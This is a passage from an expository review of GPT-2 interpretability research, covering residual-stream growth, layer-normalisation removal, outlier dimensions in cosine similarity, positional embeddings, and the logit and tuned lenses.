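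An average without reversal could still hide some cancellation, if other outputs outweigh it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, looked for this. They took the vector $v$ that one layer had added and ran the next layer's MLP twice, once normally and once with $v$ subtracted from its input. This splits what the next layer writes along $v$ into three parts:

$$\text{total along } v = A + C - D$$

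Here $A$ is what the attention sublayer writes along $v$, $C$ is what the MLP would write along $v$ even if $v$ were missing from its input, and $D$, which they call damping, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is there. They left out the first position and the five largest coordinates, since a few outlier dimensions can account for most of a cosine similarity, as *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) documents.

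In GPT-2 small and medium, the MLPs damp what the previous block wrote, but $A$ and $C$ together are larger than $D$, so on balance each block reinforces the one before it. This may partly explain why the state grows so steadily. In models like GPT-2, whose MLPs lack the gating that most newer models use, the damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Elhage and colleagues had pointed to such neurons as possible evidence of deletion.

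The lack of gating doesn't by itself explain why GPT-2 differs from the newer models, because Pythia-160m, another small model without gated MLPs, reverses the previous layer on balance. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

None of these measurements tracks the embedding itself. Dam and Gopalakrishnan averaged over pairs of adjacent blocks from roughly block 2 to block 8 in GPT-2 small, so they did not measure how block 0 affects the embedding. The direct path is a reason to expect some cancellation, but how much of the embedding GPT-2 cancels remains to be measured.

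### What happens without layer normalisation

The overshadowing account depends on layer normalisation dividing each state by a number that varies from token to token. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, has since removed this varying division from GPT-2 small, the first time this was done, using 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues then extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2.

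They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation with a constant, its average at that point in the network. This makes each normalisation linear. Replacing all the standard deviations at once broke the model, so they replaced them gradually and trained the model in between. The table gives the resulting loss (lower is better) on OpenWebText, an open corpus modelled on GPT-2's training data.

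| Model | Original | Further training, normalisation kept | Further training, normalisation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which differ by at most 0.07. Longer training did not close this gap, so the varying divisor seems to help GPT-2 a little.

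The division may matter more on unfamiliar text. On The Pile, whose code and formatting include tokens absent from OpenWebText, the altered XL had an average loss of 130. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a few sequences caused nearly all of the increase. This may be because, without the division, an unusually long state can produce even longer outputs in the blocks that follow.

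If a varying divisor makes deletion hard, a constant one should make it easier, and GPT-2's states should grow less. The huge jump at the first position did disappear. In the altered GPT-2 medium, the length there stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout.

But this is weak evidence about why the growth arose. The altered models started from weights that OpenAI had trained with normalisation, and were trained for only 300 to 800 more steps. Baroni and colleagues also added a penalty that pushed the lengths at different positions closer together, although they saw the same flattening without it. A better test would be to train two models from scratch, one with the varying divisor and one without, and compare their growth at ordinary positions.

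In the altered models, the constant at each normalisation is the average standard deviation at that depth, so it is larger where the stream is longer. A later sublayer still receives an unchanged early vector at a fraction of its original strength. Dilution therefore comes from the growth of the stream and would occur even if every token had the same divisor.

GPT-2 does use the varying divisor, at least to control how confident its predictions are. Some neurons in the last MLP write long vectors that raise or lower all the logits about equally, which alone would not change the predicted probabilities. But these vectors also make the state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. When Baroni and colleagues held three such neurons in GPT-2 medium at their average values, the original model's loss increased but the altered model's did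 not change. The altered model was also noticeably overconfident.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) leaves only the final normalisation in place. In all four sizes of GPT-2, gradually removing only the internal normalisations gave losses in the same range as removing all normalisations, including the final one.

The final divisor also complicates splitting the logits into contributions. Each term's contribution is exact only while the divisor stays fixed, but removing a term changes the divisor for all the others. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's contribution under a fixed divisor with the change in the logit when they removed the head's output from the final state. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. In the version without normalisation, they were identical.

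## Comparing vectors for word, position and context

Lengths and projection ratios follow one vector through the layers, but we can also compare the states of different tokens within a layer. If GPT-2's states retain the identity of the input word, the states at two occurrences of "dog" should be more alike than the states at "dog" and "road". Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested this on ELMo, BERT and the 12-layer GPT-2. His results suggested that almost none of this extra similarity remains at GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of that result to a few unusually large coordinates.

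### Three measures of how context changes a word

Ethayarajh took sentences from datasets of paired sentences and kept the words that occurred in at least five different contexts. For each word $w$ with $n$ occurrences, he computed its self-similarity, the average cosine between its states in different contexts:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_k(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos\left(x_k^{(i)}, x_k^{(j)}\right)$$

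Here $x_k^{(i)}$ is the state after block $k$ at the word's $i$-th occurrence. A value of 1 means the state points in the same direction in every context.

Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each word's state in a sentence and the mean of all the states in that sentence. It is high if context makes these states more similar to one another.

The third measure, maximum explainable variance, is meant to show how well one fixed vector per word could replace the word's many states. It stacks those states as the rows of a matrix and computes

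$$\mathrm{MEV}_k(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, with the largest first.

All three measures need a correction because GPT-2's states are anisotropic, meaning they tend to point in similar directions even for unrelated words. A self-similarity of 0.95 would be high if random words had an average cosine similarity of 0, but low if their average were 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted from each measure a baseline computed from randomly chosen words in the same layer.

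In GPT-2, the vectors for random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 after blocks 1 to 7. This average then rose steeply and was nearly 1 at the last layer. Corrected self-similarity fell with depth and ended close to 0, lower than in ELMo or BERT. In most layers, the vectors for words from the same sentence were no more alike than those for random words. The corrected maximum explainable variance averaged under 5% at every layer.

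Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities. These words have few distinct meanings, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its states more than its number of senses does.

### How one shared coordinate can hide a word

Suppose two occurrences of "dog" have the states (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and an occurrence of "road" has the state (0, 0, 3). Then suppose all three states gain a fourth coordinate, equal to 30.

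| Cosine between | Three coordinates | With the shared fourth coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "dog" | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| "dog" and "road" | 0 | 0.990 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.008 |

The fourth coordinate contains no information about the word, and the first three are unchanged, so a linear probe could still easily tell "dog" from "road". But the corrected self-similarity (the difference in the last row) has fallen to a hundredth of its former value.

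Subtracting the baseline can't fix this. A cosine is at most 1, so corrected self-similarity is at most 1 minus the baseline. Ethayarajh found that random words have a cosine of nearly 1 at GPT-2's last layer, so corrected self-similarity there must be nearly 0, however well the word can be identified from the states.

### GPT-2's outlier dimensions

To find out whether GPT-2 has coordinates like the fourth one in the example, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

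$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

They averaged each coordinate's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates account for most of the total at every depth after the embedding state. If anisotropy were a general property of the states, the 768 averages would be about equal.

| State | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the top three | Variation explained without the top three |
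|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding state | 0.48 | 5% | 16% | 99.6% |
| After block 0 | 0.63 | 32% | 64% | 89% |
| After block 3 | 0.55 | 30% | 72% | 78% |
| After block 7 | 0.46 | 38% | 67% | 80% |
| After block 10 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 35% |
| Last layer | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 23% |

The final column is about which pairs of tokens look more alike than others. It gives the share of the variation in the cosines that remains predictable after removing the three coordinates. Through the middle of GPT-2, the cosine still reflects the other 765 coordinates fairly well. At the last layer it mostly reflects three. (The paper prints identical figures for removing three and five coordinates at every layer, so one of the two sets may be a mistake.)

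Both studies used Hugging Face's software, so the last row probably describes the state after the final normalisation. That step multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which may explain part of the jump from 0.64 to 0.89.

No coordinate dominates in the embedding state, but three do after block 0, and they persist in later blocks. Conjecture observed the same outlier dimensions across different tokens and blocks in GPT-2 small. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the values in these dimensions depend strongly on whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the text.

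Persistent outliers can also make neighbouring layers look more alike than they are. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that the cosine between successive states in Llama 3.1 8B rises with depth, but this rise alone doesn't show that most coordinates have stopped changing.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the shared part of the states differently. It averages each word's states over many contexts to get one centroid per word, and averages the centroids. In GPT-2, the length of this overall average grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance between a centroid and the overall average is about 0.8 times that length in the early and middle layers, but 0.3 times at the last layer.

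If the centroids depart from the overall average in unrelated directions, two centroids at relative distance $r$ have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

This is 0.61 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.92 for $r = 0.3$, close to the cosines of random words above. The match is only rough, because centroids average out the effects of context and should be more alike than single states. But the cosine rises here because the shared part grows faster than the differences between words. The differences also grow, with the distance from the overall average rising from about 28 to about 114.

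### What standardising changes

Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for the large coordinates by standardising. For each coordinate $i$, they subtracted its mean over a large sample of text and divided by its standard deviation over that sample:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Subtracting the mean is enough if a coordinate is large but constant, like the 30 in the example. If the coordinate is 20 for half the words and 40 for the rest, subtracting the mean leaves −10 and 10, which are still larger than anything in the first three coordinates. Dividing by the standard deviation of 10 reduces them to −1 and 1. GPT-2's last layer needs both steps. Its outlier dimensions vary widely from token to token, so subtracting the mean alone brought little improvement.

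To test whether standardising makes cosines more informative, the researchers averaged each word's states over 200 to 500 sentences, computed the cosines of 4,577 word pairs, and checked how well the ranking of the pairs matched people's ratings of similarity. With raw cosines, GPT-2's last layer matched the ratings poorly. Standardising improved the match at every layer, and late layers then did about as well as middle ones, or better.

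Averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the effect of context, so this test shows that a word's average state still reflects its meaning at the end of GPT-2. The word's state in individual sentences could vary a lot around that average.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements on individual states after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer. The average cosine between random words was then at most 0.25 in every layer. Self-similarity was high in all layers and clearly above this baseline.

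So the high raw cosines are real, but the conclusion that GPT-2's last states hardly resemble other states for the same word does not hold. Removing the five coordinates also changes the result for sentences. Intra-sentence similarity then rises steadily with depth, which suggests that context does give the words of a sentence something in common.

High self-similarity can have several causes. The embedding may have passed through GPT-2's blocks, or the blocks may have re-encoded the word in new directions. Two occurrences of a word also tend to have similar continuations. "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama", so its late states may be alike partly because they lead to the same prediction.

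### Can one vector stand in for a word?

Timkey and van Schijndel did not retest maximum explainable variance, and the 5% figure has a different problem. If every occurrence of a word has the same state, the matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and the formula gives 100%. ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every context, so its value should be 100%. Yet Ethayarajh reports average values below 5% for all layers of ELMo, even before the correction.

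The figures for GPT-2 don't fit the formula either. For vectors of equal length, the formula gives at least their average cosine. Ethayarajh found an average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in GPT-2's middle layers, and higher values between occurrences of the same word. The uncorrected maximum explainable variance should therefore be above 60%, but he reports about 30%.

The likely explanation is that the calculation first subtracted each word's average state, as standard software for principal component analysis does. That average is the fixed vector that best approximates the word's states, as measured by squared distance. If the calculation removed it, the 5% is only the share of the remaining variation that one further direction explains, so it isn't evidence that a fixed vector would be a poor replacement for the word's states.

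This would also explain another of Ethayarajh's results. He used the first principal component of each word's states as a vector for the word and tested these vectors against human similarity ratings. On one benchmark, the vectors from GPT-2 after block 0 had a correlation of 0.012 with the ratings, compared with 0.216 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector. After centring, the first component describes how a word's uses differ, so we should not expect it to represent what they have in common.

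### Position in the embedding state

The other part of the embedding state is position, for which GPT-2 learns 1,024 embeddings. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia found that three directions account for about 90% of the variance among these embeddings in GPT-2 small. The positions form a helix when plotted along those directions, except for the first and last, which are outliers. Nothing in GPT-2's design required the embeddings to form a pattern. The helix is also clear in GPT-2 medium and large, but much less so in XL.

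The token embeddings lie mostly outside these three directions, so a linear map can largely separate a token embedding from a position embedding after the two are added.

It isn't known why the positions form a helix, but layer normalisation may be part of the reason. It rescales vectors, which would remove much of the information about position if that were encoded in their length. On a helix wound around the origin, neighbouring positions differ in direction, which rescaling preserves. Gibson (2025) found that in three sizes of GPT-2 the lengths of the position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests that this stability helps the model cope with layer normalisation.

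### Separating position from context in later layers

After the first block there is no longer a separate position vector to inspect, but averaging can estimate one. Write $x_{c,t}$ for the state at position $t$ of text $c$ in some layer. We can split it as

$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + r_{c,t}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\mu + \mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, and $\mu + \mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$. The remainder $r_{c,t}$ is whatever these averages leave out. Statisticians use the same split in two-way analysis of variance.

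Suppose one coordinate has the values 10 and 14 at the two positions of one text, and 12 and 20 at the same positions of another. The overall average is 14. The position parts are −3 and 3, the text parts are −2 and 2, and the remainders are 1 and −1 in the first text and −1 and 1 in the second.

Different texts have different words at the same position, so each word's identity mostly ends up in the remainder. A small remainder would mean that a state depends on little besides its position and the general character of the text.

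*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) estimates the position part in this way for Pythia, a family of models without position embeddings. It averages the states at each position over 32 sequences of random tokens, so that only position varies systematically. For GPT-2, it uses the learned position embeddings directly. These are exactly the position part of the embedding state, but the blocks change that part in later layers.

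We can see the change by running GPT-2 small on one token repeated 1,024 times. Because the token is the same everywhere, subtracting the average over positions from each state leaves only the part due to position. The choice of token makes little difference. At about block 2, the position part still forms a helix, in almost the same three-dimensional space as the original helix. The angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees.

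Within that space, however, the new helix has a different shape, and the positions lie at different points. A probe fitted to the original position embeddings would use the right directions but still predict the wrong position. Position information persists here through both pass-through and transformation, because the original vector is still a term in the sum and the blocks have added more position information along nearly the same directions.

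The MLP in block 0 makes some of this change. To isolate its effect, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compares the MLP's result for a token's embedding with and without the position embedding added. The difference closely matches a vector the paper derives to represent position after this step, with a median cosine similarity above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first.

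This suggests that the MLP changes the position signal in a fairly regular way. But the comparison feeds the embedding directly into the MLP, without the attention sublayer that normally comes before it. It also uses cosine similarity, so a few large coordinates could account for much of the agreement.

Position can still be identified further into the model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the residual stream of GPT-2 small into subspaces without labels. It interprets one subspace after block 4 as encoding the approximate current position, around 117 in one example. This interpretation comes from inspecting inputs that produce similar values in the subspace, so it is weaker evidence than a measured error in predicting position.

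### Position information that GPT-2 computes for itself

Later layers can get position information from causal attention as well as from the position embeddings. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly averages over 5 tokens at the fifth position and 500 at the five-hundredth. Its output can therefore depend on position even if the embeddings contain no information about it.

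Head 11 in block 4 seems to rely on this kind of information. On almost any text it attends almost only to the previous token, so it has to distinguish one position from the next. Yet if we average the position embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share the same position vector, the head's attention hardly changes. GPT-2's predictions on a simple copying task also stay about the same, and performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

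The opposite intervention leaves the position embeddings intact but stops every fifth token from attending to the one before it in blocks 0 to 3. This does disrupt the head's attention. So the head gets its precise information about the previous token from what earlier blocks computed, which is transformation. The coarse position information that survives the averaging may still be pass-through.

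### Similarity does not measure use

A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity but hardly affect GPT-2's output. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. At the last layer, three coordinates together supply 97% of the average cosine similarity, but removing any one of them left the probabilities almost unchanged.

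Conjecture reports, without giving figures, that setting outlier values to zero changes GPT-2's loss a lot. This may be compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding, because they zeroed a coordinate by setting its learned scale and shift in layer normalisation to zero. The next computation receives nothing from that coordinate, but its large value still counts towards the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides all the others.

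Zeroing the value in the residual stream itself would shrink the standard deviation as well. For the first "dog" state in the example, (3, 1, 0, 30), replacing the 30 with 0 reduces the standard deviation from about 12.5 to 1.2. After normalisation, the differences between the other coordinates would be about ten times as large. An outlier could therefore matter mainly because it changes the scale of the other coordinates. Conjecture doesn't know the mechanism or specify the layers, so this is only one possible explanation.

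The position helix occupies about three of the state's 768 dimensions, but several heads in blocks 1 to 3 use it to find the previous token. In one experiment, averaging the position part of the stream in groups of ten just before block 2 severely disrupted the attention of a head in that block. The same averaging just before block 4 had little effect on head 11 there, which reads what the earlier heads have already written.

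## Reading intermediate states as words

The logit lens applies GPT-2's output step to the state $x_k$ after an earlier block:

$$\mathrm{lens}_k(v) = \mathrm{LN}_f(x_k) \cdot e_v$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the final layer normalisation and $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. After the last block, the lens gives GPT-2's actual output. At any earlier depth, it gives the output GPT-2 would produce if every later block added nothing (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

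The lens shows how a prediction forms, using words rather than vector lengths and angles. It also led to the claim that GPT-2 discards its input, because the current token seems to disappear after the first block in GPT-2 XL.

In principle, the lens loses very little information. In GPT-2 small it maps 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, and as long as the embedding matrix has full rank, we could recover the normalised state from the scores. We lose information when we read only the few highest-scoring tokens. Dar and colleagues compared ways of turning GPT-2 medium's vectors into short lists of tokens. The transposed embedding matrix, which the lens uses, worked decently, while the top tokens from a true inverse represented the vector poorly. Even when a short list represents the vector well, a token's absence from it doesn't show that the state lacks information about that token.

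### How predictions form with depth

The lens's inventor introduced it in 2020 by applying it to GPT-2 XL as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest states sometimes decoded to nonsense. Later states gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and still later ones gave better guesses. After "an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later blocks replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million", and the final prediction was a comma rather than the correct "billion". The final prediction was usually among the top candidates by the middle blocks.

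Some information appears later in the network. When a text repeated itself exactly, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of GPT-2 XL's layers, even after the text had repeated several times.

The change can also be sudden. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, followed GPT-2 through the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". A single attention sublayer raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The two heads with the largest outputs there produced "Tokyo" together, though one head's top token was "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and the other's was "cities".

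Another of their examples shows why decoding one sublayer's output by itself is risky. In the sentence about Mary and John, the attention output in block 10 of GPT-2 small decoded to "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%. After the sublayer added this output to the stream, the lens gave "Mary" a probability of almost 93%. An output's effect depends on what is already in the stream, because the lens normalises the total and converts it to probabilities.

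A correct prediction may also appear at one layer and disappear at a later one before it settles. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) used the lens on GPT-2 as it answered questions from several documents. It measured the gap between the first layer where the prediction was correct and the layer from which it stayed correct. On average, the gap was smaller when the relevant document came first or last than when it was in the middle. How quickly a prediction settles therefore depends on where the relevant information is in the text, as well as on the model.

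### Does the input disappear after the first block?

To compare predictions at different depths, the 2020 experiments used the KL divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are the same, and large when $q$ gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. With GPT-2 XL's final output as $p$ and the lens reading at each depth as $q$, the divergence was very large at the embedding state, dropped sharply after the first block, then declined smoothly. After one block, the state already looked more like the output of the whole network than like its input. GPT-2 seemed to convert its input into a prediction immediately, rather than keep it, and to use the other 47 blocks to refine that prediction.

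Part of the sharp drop comes from how divergence is calculated. At the embedding state, the lens gives nearly all the probability to the current token. If it gives a probability of one in ten billion to a token that gets 50% in the final output, that token alone contributes about 16 bits to the divergence. A block that only made the reading less certain would remove most of this divergence, even if the current token were still easy to recognise.

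After readers suggested comparing each depth with the input instead, the inventor of the lens added a correction. With the embedding state's reading as $p$, the divergence is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that a later state assigns to the current token. This divergence also jumped after the first block, but much less, staying below 30 while the original measure had gone far above that. The current token also often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens.

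A rank of 1,000 puts a token in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so GPT-2 XL had not simply erased it. But the rank alone doesn't show that the state preserves the token. A comma is a plausible next token in many places, so it could rank fairly high whether or not the current token is a comma. To check, we would need to compare a token's rank where it is the input with its rank where it isn't. Three commas in the same passage had very different ranks through the layers, which hints that the ranks depend on more than the token's frequency.

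The word "plasma" gave a more striking result. The test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the first time about the state of matter. There are two positions to keep apart here:

- **At the first "plasma"**, the word is the input. The lens continued to rank it unusually high in later blocks.
- **At the second "say"**, the word is the correct prediction. GPT-2 XL did predict it, but it reached the top only in the last few blocks.

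Attention must have copied "plasma" to the second "say" from earlier in the text. This happened late, so some usable record of the word had survived until then.

The inventor of the lens guessed that early blocks preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. A test on the GPT-3 paper's abstract counts against this, because the tokens "G" and "PT" were not especially well preserved even at the abstract's first mention of the name.

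Another suggestion was that GPT-2 keeps a token in the form of a prediction, so that "plasma" becomes "the kind of word that follows plasma". Later blocks could then recover the original token if different tokens led to sufficiently different predictions. But the early readings, such as "Garland", were often not plausible continuations.

### What the shared matrix does to the lens

GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to score the next token, so a state that looks like its input token under the lens also predicts an immediate repeat, which is usually wrong. Training therefore leads GPT-2 to rank other tokens above the current one by the last block, whether or not the state still encodes the current token elsewhere. This partly explains why the input disappears from the lens.

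That doesn't explain why the change happens so early. In two other language models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token under the lens was often still the input token in more than half the layers. Since the change can happen later in other models, its early occurrence in GPT-2 is evidence about GPT-2's first block.

The pull towards repetition is weaker for tokens with shorter embeddings. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that function words tend to have shorter embeddings than the average token in GPT-2 small. There is therefore less repetition to cancel for words like "the" or "of".

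Some late attention heads in GPT-2 small reduce the scores of words that have already appeared. McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative explanations, one of which is that these heads may have formed during training to cancel the repetition encouraged by using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The shared matrix can't be the whole reason, because similar heads appear in models with separate matrices, but the strongest examples they found were in models that share one.

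### The effective embedding

GPT-2 could stop predicting the current token without losing track of it if the first block rewrote the token in different directions. McDougall and colleagues call this rewritten form the effective embedding. For a token $t$, it is approximately

$$\tilde e_t = \mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)$$

leaving out layer normalisation. They switch off attention when computing it, so it depends only on the token and contains nothing from the surrounding text.

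One experiment tested whether later blocks still need the original token embedding by running GPT-2 small on 3,000 documents and subtracting the embedding from the stream just after the MLP in block 0. The average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, an improvement so small that it may not mean much. But the experiment shows that on ordinary text, GPT-2 small hardly needs the token embedding to remain in the stream after block 0.

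The model can still depend on the token's identity after the token embedding is subtracted. Block 0 has already read the embedding and written its own output, which can identify the token and even contain part of the same vector. The subtraction removes the embedding carried forward unchanged but leaves block 0's transformed version in place. An average over ordinary text could also hide a few rare tokens for which the original embedding matters.

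Disabling the MLP in block 0 badly hurts GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, which fits this account. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial to the model's overall performance. Losing the re-encoding of the token could be one reason, but removing a whole layer also removes everything else it does.

A better test is whether a late head can recognise a token from its effective embedding. Head 7 in block 10 of GPT-2 small has to match the word that earlier blocks are predicting with a previous occurrence of that word in the text. For "All's fair in love and", earlier blocks predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct answer, "war", more likely.

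McDougall and colleagues tested this head directly from its weights, in two steps:

1. They used a token's unembedding vector to represent the word being predicted, and effective embeddings to represent the words in the text. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head gave its highest attention score to the matching token.
2. They then assumed that the head attended only to one token, again in its effective form. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

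The head's matching was much weaker when the researchers used effective embeddings on both sides, so it wasn't simply matching similar vectors. GPT-2 small represents "love" as a prediction differently from "love" as a word in the text, even though it embeds and scores tokens with the same matrix. This head can translate between the two representations.

On real text, the effective embedding captures only part of the input the head uses. McDougall and colleagues took passages where the head was most useful and, at the words it attended to most, kept only the part of its input that lay along the effective embedding. They then recomputed the attention. The average attention had been 0.21, and the median change was −0.09.

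A fuller version let each token pass through the earlier blocks while attending only to itself and the marker at the start of the text. With it, the median change was −0.06. So blocks after block 0 add to a token's context-free representation, and something else, probably from context, also affects the head's attention.

The effective embedding explains how an input can disappear from the lens's top predictions and still be available for copying, but it doesn't fully explain how late heads detect that input. It also suggests that GPT-2 might be able to copy "plasma" even if the word ranks low under the lens. However, these experiments used GPT-2 small, while the plasma example came from GPT-2 XL.

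### The tuned lens

The plain lens treats everything that later blocks would add as zero, but their average output is not zero. The part of the state that all words share grows through the layers, so applying the lens to an early state leaves out a large common shift. This omission, rather than the state itself, may cause some of the nonsense the lens produces at early layers.

Later blocks might also use different directions for the same information. Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems by training a matrix $A_k$ and a vector $b_k$ for each depth:

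$$\mathrm{tuned}_k(v) = \mathrm{LN}_f(A_k x_k + b_k) \cdot e_v$$

The vector can supply the missing average, and the matrix $A_k$ can move information from the directions used at block $k$ to those used at the end. Training starts with $A_k$ as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and adjusts the matrix and the vector to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and GPT-2's final output. GPT-2's weights stay fixed during this training.

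The tuned lens gave lower perplexity than the plain lens in all the model families tested, including GPT-2. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower means better predictions.) The plain lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but much worse on models such as GPT-Neo. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the plain lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. Its average prediction over a large sample of text differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

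Some of the improvement in an early layer's reading comes from correcting the lens's own error, so a better reading does not by itself mean that we have discovered an earlier prediction.

### Linear maps from early states to late ones

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, took a similar approach, but trained their maps to reproduce the final state rather than the final probabilities. They collected pairs of states from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, one random position per sentence, and found the matrix that minimises

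$$\sum_s \lVert A\,h_s^{\text{early}} - h_s^{\text{final}} \rVert^2$$

where $h_s^{\text{early}}$ and $h_s^{\text{final}}$ are the states at that position in sentence $s$. They then decoded the predicted final state into a token. For early layers of GPT-2 XL, the results on new sentences were:

| Where the decoded token ranked in GPT-2 XL's actual output | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| First | 28–45% |
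| In the top 5 | 52–74% |
| In the top 10 | 62–82% |

Until layer 44, the map matched GPT-2 XL's top prediction over 20 percentage points more often than the plain lens did. The curves for the four sizes of GPT-2 largely overlapped when plotted against relative depth.

Yom Din and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 often predicts its final output in early layers, though this happens less than half the time. Matching the final output in nearly all cases takes most of the network. In GPT-2 medium, they tried stopping at an earlier layer whenever the top-ranked token led the second by a large enough margin. When this method matched the full model's first choice 95% of the time, it saved an average of only about 3.3 of the 24 layers with learned maps and about 1.4 with the plain lens.

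The researchers also replaced individual sublayers with linear maps. Replacing attention this way stops any further movement of information between positions, because each map acts on only one position. Yet in GPT-2 medium, this did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the layer normalisation. They speculate that most of the useful exchange between positions happens early, and that later attention adds important information only in more delicate cases.

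Late copying, as with "plasma", may be such a case. The experiments used single sentences rather than whole documents, which gave GPT-2 few chances to copy a rare word from much earlier in the text. Averages over such sentences could understate the importance of late attention.

### What a trained decoder adds

A trained map can turn information about the current token into a prediction that the state itself doesn't contain. Suppose the embedding of "Barack" is (1, 0) and that of "Obama" is (0, 1), and leave out normalisation. If a state is still (1, 0), the plain lens gives "Barack" a score of 1 and "Obama" 0. Now train a map on text in which "Obama" usually follows "Barack". It could learn

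$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the decoded token would be "Obama". The state identifies only "Barack". The association between the two names is in $A$.

For GPT-2 XL, a full map has 1,600 × 1,600, or 2.56 million, learned numbers, enough to store many such associations. Some of the 28–45% could therefore reflect which words usually follow the current token. A map trained on the embedding state, which contains only the token and its position, would give a baseline for checking this. Only accuracy above that baseline would show what the blocks have contributed. Even then, a block might improve accuracy by making the token easier to read, without adding anything from context.

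If the maps learn statistics of their training text, they should do worse on other text. Yom Din and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 medium by swapping maps trained on Wikipedia with maps trained on news articles. Averaged over layers, accuracy fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other, relative to the original scores. Most of what the maps had learned carried over, but associations common to both kinds of text, such as the one between "Barack" and "Obama", would carry over too.

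Belrose and colleagues argue that training does not reward the tuned lens for learning more than the model has learned, because the lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word. This is a useful safeguard against the lens adding information that GPT-2 lacks, but the model's output also depends on what its later blocks have learned. If block 20 supplies the link from "Barack" to "Obama", training rewards a tuned lens at block 5 for learning that link itself.

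They also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same parts of the state as the model. In Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's states. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model uses, but it doesn't show whether the model has already turned that information into a prediction. In the example, removing the first coordinate would disrupt both the trained map and any later block that uses "Barack" to predict "Obama".

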